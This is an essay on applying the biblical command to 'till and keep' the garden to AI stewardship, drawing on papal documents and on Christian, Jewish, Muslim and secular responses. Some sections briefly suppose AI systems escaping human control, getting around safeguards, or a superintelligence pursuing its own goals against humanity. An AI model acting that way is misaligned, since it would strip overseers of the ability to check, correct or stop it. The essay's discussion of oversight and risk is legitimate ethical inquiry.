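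*Rerum Novarum* contains arguments that both the companies and their critics could use. In section 9, Leo XIII defended private property partly by arguing that someone who tills a piece of land leaves the imprint of his personality on it and so makes it his own. A company could say the same of a model its engineers spent years developing. But the people whose writing the model was trained on also worked, so the argument might give them some claim too. Leo XIII also distinguished the right to own wealth from a right to use it as one likes. In section 22, he wrote that a rich person receives wealth to use "as the steward of God's providence, for the benefit of others". He was writing about land and money, so any application to AI is an inference. Still, the passage on stewardship gives Leo XIV's concern a firm basis in the encyclical whose anniversary he chose.

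If company directors are stewards, it matters whom they answer to. In Christian belief they answer to God, but that doesn't help someone who wants to challenge a decision now. In law they answer mainly to shareholders, and to regulators where a government has given them the power. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system was never a customer of the company that made it, and may not know which company that is.

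Subsidiarity, which people usually invoke against the state, can also apply to AI companies. When schools and hospitals in many countries depend on one company's AI system, the company can take over decisions that belong to them, as an overbearing government might. A small country may be too weak to bargain with such a company alone, in which case subsidiarity would favour governments acting together to protect what local bodies can do for themselves.

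AsiaNews reports that, at the presentation, Olah spoke of "pressures" in the AI sector that distract from doing the "right thing". Coming from a founder of an AI company, this is good evidence that well-meaning stewards are not enough, because a company that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that does not. The National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* reports that his invitation had caused controversy beforehand and that Leo gave him special thanks. Inviting him fits the idea of a city that many people build together. But a pope has no power over an AI company comparable to Nehemiah's power to order the lenders to return the fields.

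Leo said at the presentation that AI "needs to be disarmed". According to AsiaNews, he added that disarming it would not be enough without "repairing bonds, restoring trust". This language is closer to repairing a wall than to tending a garden, and it implies that something has already broken.

### Systems that their makers cultivate

In section 98, Leo XIV writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and that even their makers understand them only partly. This fairly describes how engineers make a large AI model. They design a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, mostly random at first. They give the network examples and measure how far its outputs are from the ones they want. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats a vast number of times. No one writes the rules that the finished model follows,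 so researchers have to study it to find out how it works.

AI researchers already used the comparison. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Olah was fond of saying AI systems are "grown more than they are built". The resemblance does not prove that Leo took the idea from Olah, since others in the field also use it.

The description does not fit well with Leo's two building projects. An engineer cannot explain the numbers in a large model the way a mason can explain why each stone is where it is. The engineer is more like a gardener, who prepares the ground, chooses what to plant, and waits to see what comes up. Leo does not connect section 98 with Genesis 2:15, but a reader who does has a better argument than Benedict's in one respect. Benedict needed tilling to stand for all human work, whereas the comparison with AI depends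 on a distinctive feature of cultivation, which is that the grower directs a process without designing the result.

The comparison between farming and making AI has limits. In Genesis 2:9, God makes the trees grow, and the man tends living things that have natures of their own. A farmer who plants wheat knows roughly what healthy wheat is, and generations before him have grown it. The makers of an AI system choose its data, design and training goal, and they may be producing something no one has produced before. They are therefore more responsible for the result than a farmer is for his harvest. Calling the system "cultivated" does not excuse them for harm in the way that bad weather might excuse a farmer for a failed crop.

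Partial understanding affects keeping even more than tilling. Giustizia Insieme argues that people can protect only what they know and commit to go on knowing. A company can train a larger model without understanding the last one, so its power to till can grow faster than its ability to keep. In *Laudato Si’*, Francis's definition of keeping includes "overseeing", the part that fits AI best. The Church regards AI as a product, so people have a duty to watch over a system for the sake of those it affects, but not to preserve it for its own sake, as they might a forest.

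In practice, that would mean testing a system before release, studying how it works inside, watching how it behaves in use, and being able to withdraw it. Withdrawal becomes harder once hospitals and other businesses depend on the system, and nearly impossible once strangers have downloaded copies, so a company has to plan for it before release.

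## Responses and objections

Most readers of *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas* paid little attention to Genesis 2:15. They discussed the Note mainly for its contrast between human and machine intelligence, and the encyclical for its remarks on Babel or corporate power, or for not addressing superintelligence. The writers who apply the verse to AI most directly are Jewish, and they start from their own tradition.

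### Christian readers

Among Catholic responses, Nicholas Sawicki's *Antiqua et Nova: A Gift on Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to the theme. It lists "keeping" and "tilling" creation as one of four foundations of the Note's view of human intelligence, along with embodiment, relationships and truth. Sawicki does not develop the point, and he finds the warning about idolatry the most urgent.

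In *AI*, an editorial in the Vatican newspaper, Tornielli (2025) does not mention the verse but agrees with the Note on human control. He writes that AI is a machine, so moral responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. He also takes from the Note the test of whether AI improves people's relations with their surroundings and the environment. This test resembles the verse's idea of keeping.

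Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, mentions care for creation only once in his review for the Catholic magazine Commonweal. He accepts that machines are tools but has doubts about simulation, because he expects AI systems to pass for caring persons and some people to treat them as trusted friends. Banchoff also quotes Pius XII, who said in 1953 that technological progress "comes from God" and "can and ought to lead to God". Pius's statement was a precedent for Benedict XVI's claim that technology answers a divine command, but it did not refer to the Garden of Eden.

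Filipović approves of the Note's account of the person but thinks it separates people too sharply from their tools. He argues that humans have always approached the true and the good with the help of technology, and that their relations with machines change how they see themselves and the world. This criticism bears on stewardship, though he does not say so. A gardener can judge a spade by looking at the soil, but someone who learns about the world mostly through AI has fewer independent ways to judge its answers.

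Responses to the encyclical discuss stewardship even less. In Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026), the theologian Jaisy Joseph connects the Babel passage with Augustine's view of history as a struggle between two loves. Her colleagues praise Leo on migrants, slavery and the search for truth, but none of them mentions stewardship. Michael McCarthy, a Jesuit at Boston College, was struck most by "how little there is about AI as such".

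Protestants welcomed the encyclical too. Bird, in *The Pope Drops Spiritual Knowledge on AI*, repeats its warning that AI is not morally neutral and explains the choice it presents through the stories of Babel and Nehemiah. In the World Council of Churches' *What kind of world are we hoping to build* (2026), Heinrich Bedford-Strohm says that technology has developed faster than the rules for using it responsibly, and calls for mechanisms to protect freedom and dignity from data corporations. He is asking for human control in a political sense, and his argument does not depend on Genesis 2:15.

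### Jewish and Muslim writers

*A Jewish Response to the Challenges of AI*, a rabbi's article in the Arizona Jewish Post, quotes the verse in Hebrew and English and concludes that humans are "uniquely placed to steward and nurture this technology". It argues that only humans have the conscience to develop AI thoughtfully and that, despite their faults, they are "the best option for the job of stewardship". This claim is more modest than the Note's, which makes tilling and keeping part of how people live out the image of God.

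The Forward's opinion piece *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?* uses the verse quite differently from Benedict. It draws on a distinction made famous by Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, who found two types of human being in the two creation accounts. Adam I creates things and discovers how the world works, while Adam II, whom God places in the garden "to till it and tend it", asks why the world is the way it is. The author wants Adam II to balance Adam I, and so hopes for religious AI scientists.

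Benedict asks the same "why" question, but he treats technology itself as a response to the garden command. The Forward article assigns the making of things to Adam I and interprets the garden as a check on it. This reading avoids stretching "tilling" to cover every tool, but tilling is plainly physical work, and the article has to reinterpret it as a search for meaning.

In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warns that people who ascribe emotions, consciousness and a soul to AI risk turning an instrument into an idol. The Note gives much the same warning, and neither relies on Genesis 2:15.

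Muslims have their own idea of trusteeship. In the Quran (2:30), God announces that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or successor, on the earth. *Al-Istikhlāf framework in the age of artificial intelligence* (Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz, 2025) applies the related concept of *istikhlaf*, or human vicegerency, to responsibility in the digital era. *Conscience after Code*, an article on Islamic ethics, draws on *amanah*, meaning a trust, among other concepts. Its central claim is that AI can help with efficiency and coordination but "cannot inherit moral authority", so technology must remain an aid to people guided by conscience.

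These ideas are close to Catholic stewardship, but the Quran describes the trustee more bluntly. In 33:72, the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse the trust. The human being accepts it, and the verse calls him unjust and ignorant.

### AI researchers and secular critics

Much of *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), a speech given at the encyclical's launch, was about control, though it did not mention Genesis or stewardship. Olah repeated his view that AI models are "grown" and partly mysterious even to their makers, and he asked for informed outside critics who would tell the labs when they were failing.

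He also said that his research team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He does not know what this means. Leo XIV writes in section 99 that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. Both statements can be true, since a state might work like fear without anyone feeling afraid. But if an AI system could suffer, people might owe something to the system itself, as they do to animals, and "keeping" would mean more than protecting others from the system.

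Mark Graves, who has worked in AI and holds a theology degree, objects in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* that the Note treats AI as a tool even though it is developing forms of agency. He points out that not all humans are committed to looking after the world, and proposes guiding AI so that it supports "human flourishing, communion, and stewardship". In his view, AI might help with stewardship of the world while also needing stewardship itself.

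The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, welcomes the encyclical as support against reckless AI companies. He especially likes section 107, where Leo says that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. But he considers it a serious flaw that Leo never discusses a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals and could wipe out humanity. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that the Note had at least discussed artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk. The article also calls retraining an inadequate answer to job losses on the scale AI companies hope for.

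Häggström also cites two analyses that conclude AI very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. If so, the Note's principle that people answer for what they delegate makes Leo responsible for every sentence he signed.

Some secular readers share the pope's concern for human beings but not his reasons. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. Even if he is right, stewardship is harder to separate from theology than uniqueness is, because a steward holds something for someone else. A secular reader would have to name someone other than God to whom people are answerable, and future generations are the obvious candidate.

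In *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), John Plotz admires the encyclical's ambition and its attention to power, but has reservations about its "situated anthropocentrism". Francis used that phrase in *Laudate Deum* (2023) for the view that humans have a central value but cannot live, or understand themselves, apart from other creatures. Plotz's reservations therefore bear directly on stewardship, since Francis saw the steward as part of the garden.

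### A garden given and a machine made

In Genesis, God plants the garden and then hands it over to the man. People make AI themselves, so someone could accept the command to till and keep and still deny that it covers AI. The text of Genesis gives grounds for this objection, although none of the readers above makes it.

One reply is that the makers of AI did not start from nothing. They use metals, water and energy, and they train their models on what Olah calls "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech". Most of what goes into a model existed before the company did, and the company has to account for using it even though it built the model.

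Theologians can add a second reply. *Till and Keep and God's Indwelling* (Ferreira, 2022) reads Genesis 1-2 as a blueprint for the unfolding of God's plan for the world, while others see only an innocent prelude to the Fall. On that reading, the garden was meant to develop, and the command to till and keep it extends to what people make of it. This reply helps only those who accept the theology, and because it applies the command to everything people later build, it gives no guidance on which things to build.

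The argument from materials is stronger because it needs fewer premises, but its conclusion is narrower. It shows that a company must answer for the resources it uses and the people it affects, without showing that the model is itself a garden entrusted to the company. The Arizona rabbi seems to recognize this, and by the end of the column asks people to steward "the impact of AI technology on the world". That position is easier to defend and loses little of practical importance.

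### Stewards who lack control

A steward can be responsible for goods only if he has some control over them. Olah's description of models that grow in partly mysterious ways puts that control in doubt, and the superintelligence Häggström describes would remove it altogether. Their worries amount to an objection to stewardship, though neither of them is attacking the idea.

A defender can answer that stewards have never had complete control and that this lack of control creates duties. A farmer cannot fully control a bull, so he builds a fence before he buys one, and if he cannot build a fence that would hold it, he should not buy it. By the same reasoning, a company that does not know how to keep a system under control has a reason not to build or release it. Leo offers some support in section 107, where he calls for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is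 accelerating".

This reply works well before a system exists but badly afterwards. A single company with competitors would also find it hard to act on, so Leo is right to make it a political matter. But his reasons in section 107 are that communities need time to take part and that a few people should not impose their morality on everyone else. He does not say that people should slow down because a system might escape their control, so Häggström's criticism stands.

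Häggström suspects that section 99 explains why Leo omits the loss of control over AI. Leo says there that AI merely imitates certain functions of human intelligence and does not understand what it produces. Someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never threaten humanity's position, but that does not follow. A system can get around a safeguard without understanding anything in Leo's sense, which includes growing in wisdom through relationships. Leo grants in the same section that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. He could keep his view of the inner life of machines and still take the loss of control seriously.

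### Hard cases

The command to till and keep is also very general. CAPP-USA, the Catholic group that published Sawicki's essay, reports the criticism that the Note as a whole lacks specific guidelines for developers and policymakers. Filipović criticizes it more sharply, saying that the Note identifies the concentration of power in a few companies as a problem but does not address what anyone can do about it, how to make AI a public good, or how to translate ethics into design. He also regrets that it omits the debate about global regulation, even in its section on war.

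In paragraph 110, the dicasteries offer a method instead of detailed rules, which is to evaluate each application of AI in its context. Because the effects of a use "may not always be predictable from their inception", they say society should respond at every level, according to subsidiarity, as those effects become clearer.

This is sensible for many decisions. A school that wants to use an AI tutor can try it with one class for a term, see whether the pupils learn to work without it, and stop if they do not. The teachers and parents know those pupils better than any Vatican department does. Detailed rules would also soon be out of date, as Leo admits in section 98 is true of any statement about AI.

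Waiting for the effects to become clearer is much less sensible where the first bad result could be a disaster. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, no school or family can deal with the problem. Under subsidiarity, responsibility then falls to national and international authorities, and they need rules before the model is released. The dicasteries could accept all of this without changing their principles, but they leave the work to others. Muslim scholars have a body of law to help with that kind of work. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) draw on *fiqh*, Islamic jurisprudence, to guide how people develop and use AI.

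### Stewards less able than their tools

In paragraph 8, the dicasteries describe AI systems as "narrow", meaning that their makers typically design them for specific and limited functions. In paragraph 12 they deny that AI can think, and in paragraph 32 they call its computational abilities only a fraction of the human mind's capacities. Graves already doubted this in 2025, pointing out that AI could pass bar and medical exams and solve mathematics problems that few humans can.

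The description of AI as narrow is now out of date. Rieck, in *Some Comments on “Magnifica Humanitas”*, notes that OpenAI disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry at about the time the encyclical appeared, and by late 2026 AI had proved other major open theorems. The dicasteries could reply that mathematics is the least surprising place for AI to excel, since in paragraph 31 they describe AI as confined to "a logical-mathematical framework". But in paragraph 33 they say human intelligence is capable of "surprising insights", and it is hard to deny that the solution to a problem that had defeated mathematicians is such an insight.

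Whether this matters for stewardship depends on why humans are the stewards. If they are stewards because they are the most skilful creatures on earth, they could lose that position. Some of the Note's language suggests this reason, since it says people till and keep by using their intelligence and skills. But when the dicasteries discuss dignity in paragraph 34, they say that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements, and that this applies to people who are unconscious. Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* finds the same idea in Leo's encyclical, that dignity "is not a function of intelligence, usefulness, productivity, or eloquence".

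Dignity alone does not make someone a steward, because an unconscious person has full dignity but cannot look after anything. Responsibility is a better basis for stewardship. The dicasteries reserve responsibility for humans, and their footnote on future systems applies this to any machine. A machine that proved a theorem, however difficult, would therefore not change who must answer for the world. The Arizona rabbi and *Conscience after Code* reach the same position through different arguments.

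Skill still matters indirectly. Humans can remain stewards of an AI system that is better than they are at mathematics, but probably not if they lose the ability to check and stop it. Similarly, the trustee of a child's inheritance may hire an accountant who knows far more about money than she does and remain the trustee, but she has to know enough to notice if he is stealing, and she must be able to dismiss him. Both conditions get harder to meet as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them.

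Graves would question the premise that only humans can be responsible. He wants people to address AI's moral agency as it develops and still try to hold humanity responsible for the future it creates. If he is right, humans might one day share the task with some of their machines. The footnote rules this out, so Graves and the dicasteries disagree about what a moral agent is.

### Practical effect

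The clearest institutional result so far is the Vatican's Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Leo established the day after he signed the encyclical, according to Antonio Spadaro's *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026). Seven Vatican institutions make up the commission and take turns coordinating it.

Outside the Vatican there is interest and some praise. In April 2026, a month before the encyclical, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to hear religious leaders. Rabbi Joseph Potasnik spoke to them about Judaism and AI and quoted Deuteronomy. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reports that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release, though an endorsement does not commit anyone to build, test or withhold a system.

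No known government policy, company commitment or church guideline applies the command to till and keep to AI. A diocese or Catholic school may well have used the phrase in a little-noticed local document. Even then, it would be hard to show that the verse changed a decision that concern for human dignity alone would not have changed.
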